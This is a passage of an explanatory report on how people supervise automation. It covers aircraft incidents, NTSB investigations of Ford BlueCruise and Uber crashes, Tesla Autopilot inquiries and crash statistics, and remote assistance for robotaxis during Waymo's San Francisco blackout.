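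The crew could therefore neither understand nor predict what the automation was doing, but they still landed the aircraft because their interventions worked. Each false command was brief, the aircraft was seven miles up, and pulling back on the stick was both the natural response and the right one. The Lion Air crew of 28 October 2018 also recovered, by cutting off a system whose behaviour they could not explain. An operator may not need to know what is wrong with the automation if a simple action removes it from control and the operator has time to find that action.

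Comparing Qantas 72 with Air France 447 also makes it harder to condemn the French crew for ignoring the stall warning. The Qantas pilots had the same warning on the same type of aircraft and correctly judged it to be false. A rule of always obeying it would have saved flight 447 but might have made the situation worse for the Qantas crew. The true and false warnings sounded alike, and pilots could tell them apart only by checking pitch, thrust and the other speed displays. In 1996, the crew of a Birgenair Boeing 757 stalled and crashed near Puerto Plata after one pilot's airspeed display failed and they received overspeed and stall warnings together. Gawron says the conflicting warnings apparently confused them.

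### Why recoveries seldom enter the record

Qantas 72 got a full investigation because so many people were hurt. If everyone had been wearing a seat belt, probably only specialists would know about it. Most successful recoveries attract much less attention, so researchers who study only accidents can mistake a common factor for a dangerous one.

Gawron's table of accidents and incidents related to automation includes three involving descent settings on the Airbus A320. Pilots could then set a descent either as an angle or as a rate in feet per minute, depending on the mode. In 1988 a crew approaching Gatwick wanted a three-degree descent but were in vertical speed mode, and nearly landed three miles short. In 1990 a pilot at San Diego set 3,000 feet a minute instead of 3.0 degrees and caught the mistake only when well below the proper path. In January 1992 an Air Inter crew approaching Strasbourg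 apparently made the same kind of error, setting 3,300 feet a minute instead of 3.3 degrees, and flew into the ground.

The three crews seem to have made nearly the same mistake. They differed in whether someone noticed it before the aircraft got too low, which may have depended on visibility and terrain as much as on the crew. A count of fatal accidents would include only one of the three cases of this confusion in Gawron's table, and the table itself includes only reported events. The crew recovered in flight in seven of its 26 entries. These figures can't be used to estimate a recovery rate, because the FAA team that compiled most of the table chose its examples to illustrate problems.

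Voluntary reports do not fully correct the bias. Lack of mode awareness was a factor in only 6% of the reports that the FAA team analysed in 1996. The team suggested that this may be because pilots cannot easily report what they did not notice. Even when crews notice a problem, they may report it imprecisely, which the BEA complains often leaves investigators without prompt testimony or the cockpit recording, which is soon overwritten. The 13 airspeed failures are informative largely because the BEA looked for them after an accident that killed 228 people.

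The percentages that the FAA's later working group drew from 26 accidents have the same limitation. Suppose crews misread the mode in a quarter of such accidents. Misreading it would usually be harmless if crews also did so on one normal flight in a hundred, but extremely dangerous if they did so on only one in a million.

A recording also cannot show what a crew would have done with a different display. The BEA could remove the pilot's inputs from its simulation of flight 447 and calculate where the aircraft would have gone, because engineers know the equations of flight. It had no such way to predict how two frightened copilots would have responded to a message that the airspeeds disagreed, or to a dial showing the angle of attack. The BEA was suitably cautious about the dial, asking the European and American regulators to evaluate whether to require one. Finding out whether it would help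 requires testing it with pilots who do not expect to stall.

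## What road crash investigations found

Cars' records are much poorer than airliners'. The Air France investigators had two hours of cockpit audio, while a Ford that hit a stopped car in Texas in 2024 had saved data on where its driver was looking for only the last five seconds before the crash. Few other road crashes have left even that much evidence of how the driver was supervising the automation.

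The Texas crash was one of two that happened eight days apart. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E was in the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, when it drove into stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both investigations.

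### How the car judged attention

Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving on certain mapped motorways. A camera on top of the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. The software treats the driver as distracted after they look away from the road ahead for five seconds without a break. It then shows a warning on the instrument panel and sounds a chime unless the driver is already looking at the panel. If the driver still doesn't look back at the road, the warnings get more urgent, and eventually the car slows to 10 km/h or stops.

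Any look at the road resets the five-second timer, even one lasting only 0.2 seconds. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and back for 0.2 would see the road for

0.2 ÷ 5.0 = 4%

of the trip without ever getting a warning. Hardly anyone would drive like that on purpose. But the rule depends only on the longest single look away, so a driver can take in very little of the road and still satisfy it.

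### San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving his Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10, following directions on its central screen to a charging station. He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. A Honda had stopped in the centre lane, possibly because its driver was extremely drunk. The road was straight, lit and almost empty, and the Honda was in view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds, before the Ford hit it at 74.7 mph (120 km/h). The Honda's driver died.

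The Ford alerted its driver to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. Each alert came after he had looked elsewhere for at least five seconds. The timing of the second alert means he was already looking away when the Honda came into view 12 seconds before impact, and he continued to look away for about four seconds. The camera system recorded where he looked in the last five seconds, during which the car travelled about 167 metres at 33.4 metres a second.

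| Seconds before impact | Where the driver was looking | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 47 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 13 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 53 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 13 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 33 m |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 7 m |

The driver looked at the road for a total of one second, in glances of at most 0.4 seconds. (One passage of the report gives the total as 0.4 seconds, but the glances it lists add up to one second.) Throughout this period the system rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert. This was consistent with its own rule, because his longest look away lasted 1.6 seconds, which is also within the two-second maximum that federal guidelines recommend for in-car screens. The NTSB calculates that he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

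A car braking hard from this speed, at 8 metres per second squared, needs

33.4² ÷ 16 ≈ 70 metres

to stop, which it covers in 2.1 seconds at its original speed. The driver was looking at the screen when that deadline passed. His last look at the road before it had ended 3.2 seconds before impact, so he would have had 1.1 seconds to realise that the Honda was not moving and brake fully. He could have swerved a little later, but he probably never recognised the danger. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people who rarely encountered hazards missed 57% of them when they saw the scene only briefly.

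The driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." About two weeks later, according to Ford's notes of a conversation with him, he said he had definitely been paying attention to the road. He had an obvious motive to say so, but he may also have believed it. In the Macquarie University simulator, people felt more aware but reacted more slowly under automation than when driving themselves.

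The car was also poorly equipped to deal with a stopped vehicle. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control is designed not to respond to any vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. The speed limit here was 70 mph, so even a driver who obeyed it could be going too fast for the cruise control to slow down for a stopped car. Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, was switched on but did not detect a hazard. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to respond to a stationary vehicle at night and at such speed. The driver was therefore the only real safeguard, but the owner's manual did not mention the cruise control's limitation.

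The NTSB attributes his distraction to over-reliance on the automation. This inference is reasonable, although people also look at navigation screens in ordinary cars and nobody recorded how this man behaved when he was steering. A driver steering by hand at 75 mph would find it hard to look away for half of a 30-second period, because the car would start to leave its lane. A woman driving ahead of him without cruise control had seen the Honda and changed lanes in time. Her success shows that avoiding the Honda was possible, though not how many other drivers would have managed it.

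### Philadelphia

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95, in a long-term work zone, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra, and both men died.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact (limit) | 74.7 mph (70) | 72.4 mph (45) |
| Ford driver's condition | Police found no sign of intoxication | Estimated blood alcohol of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL (legal standard 0.08), and cannabis |
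| Likely distraction | Navigation screen | Phone |
| Last alert to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| System's rating in the last 5 seconds | Attentive, medium to high confidence | Attentive, high confidence |
| Longest possible view of the stopped car | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds |

The monitoring system recorded the Philadelphia driver as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds before the crash. But a photograph it took two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had another driver sit in the same position in the same model of car and look at a phone at the top of the wheel. The system recorded him as looking at the windscreen every time. Its camera faces the driver, so it does not show anything between the steering wheel and the windscreen.

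The driver may have had less than five seconds to see the Elantra, because a car ahead of her had swerved around it. The Ford was still tracking a moving vehicle, probably that car, 1.8 seconds before impact. It detected the Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact and assigned that detection a confidence of zero out of five. The NTSB calculates that a driver traveling at the 45 mph speed limit could have had the Elantra in view for 7.9 seconds.

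BlueCruise did not prevent any of this speeding. Ford offers a function that ties the cruising speed to the speed limit, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it, and it was evidently off. Even if it had been on, the car could still have travelled at 65 mph, because drivers can set the function to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph.

The driver's impairment, her phone use and the car's speed make it impossible to say how much the automation contributed. A drunk driver looking at her phone might have hit the Elantra in a car without automation. The crash is therefore weak evidence that automation makes people inattentive, but much better evidence of a flaw in the monitoring, because the result of the test with the phone did not depend on whether the original driver was sober.

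### The Board's recommendations and Ford's position

The NTSB found that the probable cause of each crash was the driver's failure to respond to the vehicles ahead. It attributed this failure to distraction caused by over-reliance in both crashes, and also to impairment in Philadelphia. The contributing factors it listed included the car's inability to detect the Honda in San Antonio and Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise in Philadelphia. In the agency's news release, chairwoman Jennifer Homendy put more emphasis on the companies and regulators, saying that "we cannot take a 'hands off' approach to hands-free driving technology" (NTSB, 2026).

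The Board made six new recommendations:

- The Department of Transportation should publish guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds that suit what each system can do.
- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, should require cars with Level 2 systems to notify the manufacturer automatically of a reportable crash.
- NHTSA should require these cars to record how the automation was operating and what alerts it gave.
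- NHTSA should require driver monitoring that adds up short looks away, distinguishes the road from a phone held in front of it, and issues alerts soon enough to keep looks away short.
- Ford should make the same changes to the monitoring in its new vehicles.
- Ford should prevent drivers from using BlueCruise with automatic emergency braking off, and should limit how far the car can exceed the speed limit.

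None of these recommendations is binding. In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked all three recipients to reply within 90 days, by 13 July. In 2017, after the first fatal crash it investigated involving a Level 2 system, the NTSB asked the department and NHTSA for rules on recording data. It closed those requests in the 2026 report and classified the response as unacceptable.

Ford told investigators that at long range, sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped vehicle, and that a car braking hard for no reason endangers the traffic behind it. It said it weighed this risk in a way that was "consistent with the industry", which was probably true. The NTSB notes that two organisations that rate Level 2 systems had both scored BlueCruise well against its competitors, and it credits Ford with restricting hands-free driving to suitable roads.

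This is a fair answer to the complaint that the car should have braked, but it doesn't explain why the manual left out the 65 mph cut-off or why a 0.2-second glance counted as attention. If a car cannot reliably respond to a stopped vehicle at motorway speed, its driver must watch the road more closely at that speed, and the driver monitoring system should require it.

### A trained operator in Tempe

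Both Ford drivers were ordinary motorists, but a professional operator in an Uber test car also failed to keep watching the road. On 18 March 2018 the car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automation, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had trained the operator behind the wheel, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the operator spent about a third of the trip looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before impact.

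The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was roughly 100 metres away. At its speed of 44 mph, a car braking hard can stop in about 24 metres. But the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and each time it changed the label it lost track of how she had been moving. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any response, to avoid braking for false alarms, so the operator got an audible alert only 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, too late for anyone to respond. The operator could have prevented the crash only by watching the road, as the company's procedures required.

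The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, but also found that Uber had an inadequate safety culture. The company had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its automation was driving. A few months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two people to one. A camera recorded the operator, but managers seldom checked the footage, so they had no good way of finding out that she was watching her phone. Parasuraman and Riley would call this abuse of automation.

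Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The one-second delay and Ford's 65 mph cut-off addressed the same problem. A car that brakes for every possible obstacle will often brake unnecessarily. Making the car less sensitive leaves the human to handle more real obstacles, which is safe only if the human is watching. A company that makes this choice therefore needs evidence about how its operators behave, and Uber had the means to collect it.

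### Tesla Autopilot

The NTSB's earlier Level 2 cases mostly involved Tesla's Autopilot, which at the time monitored attention by measuring the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. Before the first fatal crash, at Williston in Florida in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds in total. In a 2018 crash at Mountain View in California, the driver was playing a game on his phone. These cases may not be typical, and individual investigations cannot show how common such behaviour is.

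NHTSA investigated Tesla's Autopilot from August 2021 to April 2024. It reviewed 956 crashes, excluded about half of them because of insufficient data or other causes, and sorted the remaining 467 into three groups.

| Crashes | What happened |
|---|---|
| 211 | The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to |
| 145 | The car left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet |
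| 111 | The car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering without meaning to |

The largest group of crashes is consistent with over-reliance on Autopilot. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes for which NHTSA could estimate the time. The agency concluded there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part.

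The group of 111 crashes has had less attention but is probably the best evidence that mode confusion contributes to road crashes. Drivers turned the wheel enough to cancel the automated steering and apparently did not realise that the car had stopped steering itself. Several of the 16 drivers in the Gothenburg study also switched Level 2 off by accident and noticed only later. NHTSA mostly had to infer what drivers believed from vehicle data, whereas the Gothenburg researchers could ask them.

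The total also does not measure risk, because NHTSA did not compare it with a matching set of crashes in ordinary cars. Drivers in those cars also run into obstacles that were visible for five seconds.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and updated their software to give more prominent warnings. NHTSA closed its investigation because of the recall, but opened another at the same time to find out whether the recall had worked. Updated cars had continued to crash, and owners could reverse part of the change.

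### The Full Self-Driving inquiries

Full Self-Driving goes further than Autopilot by handling city streets, junctions and traffic lights, but it is still a Level 2 system. NHTSA has two large inquiries into it, each about a different kind of failure.

The first investigation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in fog, sun glare and dust. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, and raised it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, from CarComplaints.com, reports that it covers more than 3.2 million cars. FSD relies on cameras, and a separate function is meant to check how well they can see and warn the driver. NHTSA found that these warnings were late or missing. In some incidents, the car lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Regulators think there have been more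 such crashes than the nine they are examining.

According to Land Line, an engineering analysis indicates that the agency has found enough to suggest a real and significant problem, and such an analysis can lead to a recall. Outsiders have little chance of judging the evidence, because nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's public page when Land Line looked were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

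The second inquiry, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that the inquiry covers 2.9 million cars, essentially all those with the system, and that complaints had risen from 58 to 62 by December. NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline for answering its questions to 23 February 2026. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers that the car cannot drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. Many of the drivers involved said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically.

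Both statements can be true, and together they describe a difficult job. In the BlueCruise crashes the car carried on when it should have stopped, and an attentive driver could have seen the obstacle coming. A driver waiting at a red light has no obstacle to look for, and must instead notice that the car has wrongly begun to move. If it accelerates gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it travels

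½ × 2 × 3² = 9 metres

in three seconds, which at many junctions is far enough to be in the path of crossing traffic. The driver also has to be sure that the movement is a mistake. Someone who has watched the car handle a thousand traffic lights correctly may well lose a second wondering whether the light has changed.

In July 2026, federal investigators found that the driver in one fatal crash had overridden Tesla's Full Self-Driving before impact. The override alone does not establish whether the software was at fault. A driver might override the system because it made a real error, because they pressed the wrong pedal, or because they misunderstood what the car was about to do, and each cause would call for a different remedy. Investigators need to know what the car was doing in the seconds before the driver acted to tell these causes apart.

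### Whether Level 2 prevents crashes

Tesla argues that its systems make driving safer overall. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot technology, compared with one for every 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it. It put the US average at one for every 702,000 miles.

The comparison with the American average is the weaker of the two. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, whereas the national figure comes from police reports, which include many milder crashes. The average American car is also much older than the average Tesla and less likely to have automatic emergency braking.

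Comparing Teslas with Teslas removes those problems but, like the naturalistic studies, is distorted by drivers' choice of road. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. Suppose that cars crash once in 5 million miles on motorways and once in a million elsewhere, and that automation makes no difference at all. If 90% of automated miles and 30% of manual miles are on motorways, the crash rates per million miles are

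automated: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28

manual: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.76

Miles driven on Tesla's Autopilot appear nearly three times as safe as other miles, but lower crash rates on motorways seem to explain much of the difference. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, found this when he adjusted Tesla's published figures for road type and drivers' ages in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles Under Sparse Data*. Tesla could settle the question, because it knows where each of its cars was and which system was on.

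Even a fair comparison of this kind would measure the car and driver together (*p* × *q*), not *q* alone, the driver's chance of failing to rescue the car. A low crash rate could come from excellent software with a sleepy driver or from poor software with an alert one.

Researchers can also avoid relying on the manufacturer by comparing cars that have a Level 2 system with similar cars that have only collision warnings and emergency braking. The NTSB describes a 2024 study of this kind by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It covered Nissan and BMW models from 2013 to 2019, adjusted for differences such as headlight quality, and found that the cars with Level 2 did not have a lower crash rate. The Highway Loss Data Institute, the IIHS's sister organisation, reached a similar conclusion from insurance claims. The IIHS regards Level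 2 as a convenience. There is much stronger evidence that collision warnings and emergency braking prevent crashes.

These studies are more independent than Tesla's figures, but they could easily miss a real effect. They compare cars with and without the system, regardless of whether it was on. Suppose that only 5% of a car's crashes happen in conditions where its owner would use Level 2. If the system reduced or increased those crashes by a fifth, total crashes would change by only 1%, which would be very hard to detect among all the other differences between cars and owners. So the studies give good reason to doubt claims of a large overall benefit, but they cannot exclude a moderate benefit or harm while the system is on. The cars were also early models that required hands on the wheel, and drivers may treat hands-free systems differently.

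### Why crash counts cannot rank manufacturers

Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the event. These include crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, deploy an airbag or require a tow truck. By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total. Ford had reported 35, and nine manufacturers had reported fewer than ten each. These counts depend heavily on how each company finds out about crashes, so they don't show on their own that Teslas are far more dangerous.

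Tesla's cars send data to the company after a crash, and 83% of Tesla's crash reports came from this data. Ford's data-collection programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB contacted the company. Without the post and the NTSB's contact, the two crashes might not have appeared in the federal count for Level 2.

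Taking out the reports that came from the cars themselves leaves Tesla with about

0.17 × 2,439 ≈ 415,

still some twelve times as many as Ford. This rough adjustment probably favours Tesla, which would have heard about some of the other crashes by different routes. The remaining gap could reflect more cars, more miles with the system on, use on more difficult roads or a higher risk per mile. The database cannot distinguish between these explanations because manufacturers don't have to report how far people drive with the systems on. The NTSB had asked for that mileage in 2017.

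The 30-second rule rightly includes crashes in which the driver took over too late or the automation switched itself off just before impact, but it also includes some in which the driver had been in full control for 25 seconds and the automation was irrelevant. Telling these cases apart requires a detailed account of each crash, and much of that detail is missing from the public records. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three additional deadly crashes in which federal filings listed one of Tesla's systems as engaged. Redactions make it hard for the public to learn what the car did or whether the driver had time to respond.

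## Remote operators and smaller crews

Nobody in a driverless taxi has to watch the road, which removes the risk of a crash caused by a distracted driver. People still help the cars from offices, sometimes on another continent, and each of them serves many vehicles. Outsiders know little about how well these remote staff normally perform, because most of the evidence comes from their employers or from incidents that became public. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a smaller change, in which one pilot flies alone during cruise while the other rests.

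### How a driverless car gets help

In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. The replies from Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, and from taxi companies such as Waymo and Motional describe roughly the same procedure:

1. The car meets something its software cannot interpret with enough confidence, such as an unusual road closure. It sends a request, and may stop or keep driving in the meantime.
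2. Software assigns the request to a free agent. At Waymo, the agent must hold a certificate for that type of question.
3. The agent sees video from the car's outside cameras, a fraction of a second old, along with the car's question or its proposed plan.
4. The agent answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
5. The car compares the suggestion with what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
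6. The agent returns to the pool and takes a request from another car.

Waymo's agents do not watch cars between requests, so they avoid the long, uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not do well. But they are at a disadvantage when they join in the middle of an event, because they have not seen the minutes before it. Plant operators used to come in early to learn what had been happening before they took over.

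In remote driving, a person at a distance steers and brakes in real time, and network delay matters much more. Suppose a remote driver sees a hazard ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second. The video takes 0.25 seconds to arrive, the driver takes a second to react, and the command takes another 0.25 seconds to get back. Before it starts to brake, the car covers

13.9 × (0.25 + 1 + 0.25) ≈ 21 metres.

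At 10 mph (16 km/h) it would cover less than 7 metres. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. Nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance.

Tesla allows remote driving at up to 10 mph. According to Tesla's letter, staff may take direct control only as a last resort, starting from a standstill, to move a car out of an awkward position. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it off a fast road, and says it has never used the tool outside training.

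The safety engineer Philip Koopman thinks the industry makes too much of the difference between advising a car and driving it. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that the important question is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. He is right that the two should be assessed together, but the distinction is still useful because an agent advising a stationary car can safely take ten seconds to think.

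### What the companies disclose

Waymo has published the fullest staffing figures. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. Some agents belong to a senior team that deals with collisions and the police, and some cars are parked or charging, so the ratio on the road at a given moment could be quite different.

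| Company | Can remote staff move the vehicle directly? | Average one-way delay | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | No | 0.10–0.14 s | Michigan |
| Motional | No | 0.30 s from the car, 0.08 s back | Nevada |
| Nuro | No | 0.20 s | United States |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed | Texas, California |
| Waymo | Only the 2 mph tool | 0.15 s (US), 0.25 s (abroad) | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines |

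The differences in delay would be a serious risk for remote driving, but they are probably minor for remote assistance, although the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats them as serious. Waymo wrote in its letter that advice takes "a matter of seconds" to reach the car, and most of that time must be the agent looking and deciding. Advice can still go out of date. A cyclist at 5 metres a second covers 20 metres in four seconds, so the car has to check the scene again before acting.

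Waymo is also the only one of the seven with agents abroad. About half its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. That could matter when they answer a question about Texas traffic law, but it hardly matters for other tasks, such as checking whether a passenger has left the seats dirty.

Working conditions vary widely. Aurora's staff work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility's staff work shifts of seven and three-quarter hours and must take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days. Nobody outside the companies can judge which of these arrangements is good enough without figures for how often agents answer wrongly.

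All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their vehicles need help. Motional did say that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. This may reflect a large improvement, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request increased.

Cruise, a rival that has since closed its robotaxi service, was more open. It said in November 2023 that its cars received remote help about once every four to five miles. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour. If they asked once every five miles, each of the 70 agents would get

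24,000 ÷ 5 ÷ 70 ≈ 69

requests an hour, more than one a minute. Waymo says that its rate per mile has fallen considerably over time and that its cars settle the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers. The real workload could therefore be much lighter than this, but the company has not released the number that would show it.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children. The car sent a query to a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, according to the NTSB, and there was no crash.

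Waymo already knew its cars had trouble with school buses. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the company recalled the cars in December after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. In this incident, the car acted correctly until a person instructed it to do otherwise.

Every company assured the senator that its vehicles reject unsafe advice, but his office says the incident casts doubt on that. The assurance is more believable for advice about a route, because a car can check a suggested path with its own sensors. Waymo has published a video in which one of its cars waits for a cyclist before following an agent's route. The assurance is less believable when a car needs an agent to confirm whether a bus's signals are active, because its software has not determined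 this and so has little basis for rejecting the answer.

The senator's office also wonders whether the agent lacked an American licence or had a slow connection. Neither seems likely for someone working in Michigan. The traffic may instead have misled the agent, since a car passed the bus just before the reply.

*A Blueprint for Improving Automated Driving System Safety* (D'Agostino, Michael and colleagues, 2024) warns that remote operators, like drivers, may come to over-trust a vehicle. An agent who reviews a car's proposed plans could start approving them out of habit. The bus case does not fit that description well, because the agent's answer released a car that was suitably cautious. It looks more like an ordinary mistake about what was on the screen.

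### When every car asks at once

Suppose ten agents each need 30 seconds on average to deal with a request. Together they can answer 20 a minute. If requests arrive at random at an average of 10 a minute, the agents are busy

10 × 0.5 ÷ 10 = 50%

of the time, and a car hardly ever has to wait. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that some requests take much longer than others, gives these average waits:

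| Requests per minute | Agents' time in use | Average wait for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.2 s |
| 18 | 90% | 20 s |
| 19 | 95% | 50 s |
| 20 or more | 100% | Keeps growing |

Nearly all the deterioration happens close to full capacity. A manager who looks only at the first row might conclude that ten agents are too many.

Suppose a power cut makes 300 cars request help at almost the same moment, while the usual 10 requests a minute keep coming. The agents can answer 20 requests a minute, so the last of the 300 cars waits 15 minutes. New requests take up half that capacity, so the backlog shrinks by only 10 a minute and takes half an hour to clear. If the scenes are confusing and each answer takes a minute instead of 30 seconds, capacity drops to 10 a minute. That only matches the usual flow, so the backlog does not clear.

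Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. They treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and had not yet adapted them to its current size.

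According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California regulator, some signals had failed by noon, and the cars coped for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests from the cars rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time driving in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, some of them due to ordinary traffic. If 70 agents had each taken 30 seconds per request, they could have answered all 829 cars once in about six minutes. But the same cars could keep rejoining the queue, because a car that gets through one dark junction soon reaches another. The day's total of 7,000 dark junction crossings comes to about eight per car.

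In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove away by itself. In the rest, Waymo had to retrieve the car manually. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counts at least 63 retrievals, which is consistent with that percentage. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars.

Companies use stopping as the fallback because a stationary car is usually safe for its passengers, but it can endanger other people. SFCTA says Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services and once waited 53 minutes on hold.

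Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out another weakness. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have needed to free particular cars first, and answering requests in order of arrival does not do that. Even with good advice from an agent, a car cannot move if another stalled car is blocking it.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate, because the software generated the requests. Waymo's fixes address both. An alert now warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests.

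Reducing the number of requests is a better remedy than hiring more operators. In the example, doubling the staff to 20 would still leave the last car waiting seven and a half minutes. But marking a blackout would not prevent the different requests that cars would send after an earthquake or a flood. If the mobile network also failed, the cars could not send requests at all. Motional and Nuro say their vehicles would then bring themselves to a safe stop, but this is much less reassuring if several hundred cars stop in the same district than if one does.

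Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret, but released the count of stops three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, it still declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars in operation or to say when it would have more capacity.

### After a collision

Remote staff can do little to prevent a collision, because the car has to brake long before anyone could answer a request, but they can affect what happens afterwards. In January 2026 a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but struck a pupil in Santa Monica, California, who had minor injuries. The NTSB says the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

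In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving Cruise car, which braked hard but ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. The car did so without waiting for human input, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) along the road.

The car performed this minimal risk manoeuvre based on a wrong assessment of the situation. A driver who had felt the impact would very probably have got out to look. A remote agent might also have stopped the car from moving, but only if the company had required the car to wait for approval and the agent had realised from the cameras that someone was underneath. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

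The blackout and the Cruise collision suggest opposite designs, because waiting for a remote operator can leave cars blocking a city's streets, while proceeding without one can let a car act on a serious error. Waiting after a collision seems clearly worthwhile, since collisions are rare and seldom happen to hundreds of cars at once. Waiting whenever a car is unsure about a traffic light is harder to justify.

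### A car that its occupant cannot drive

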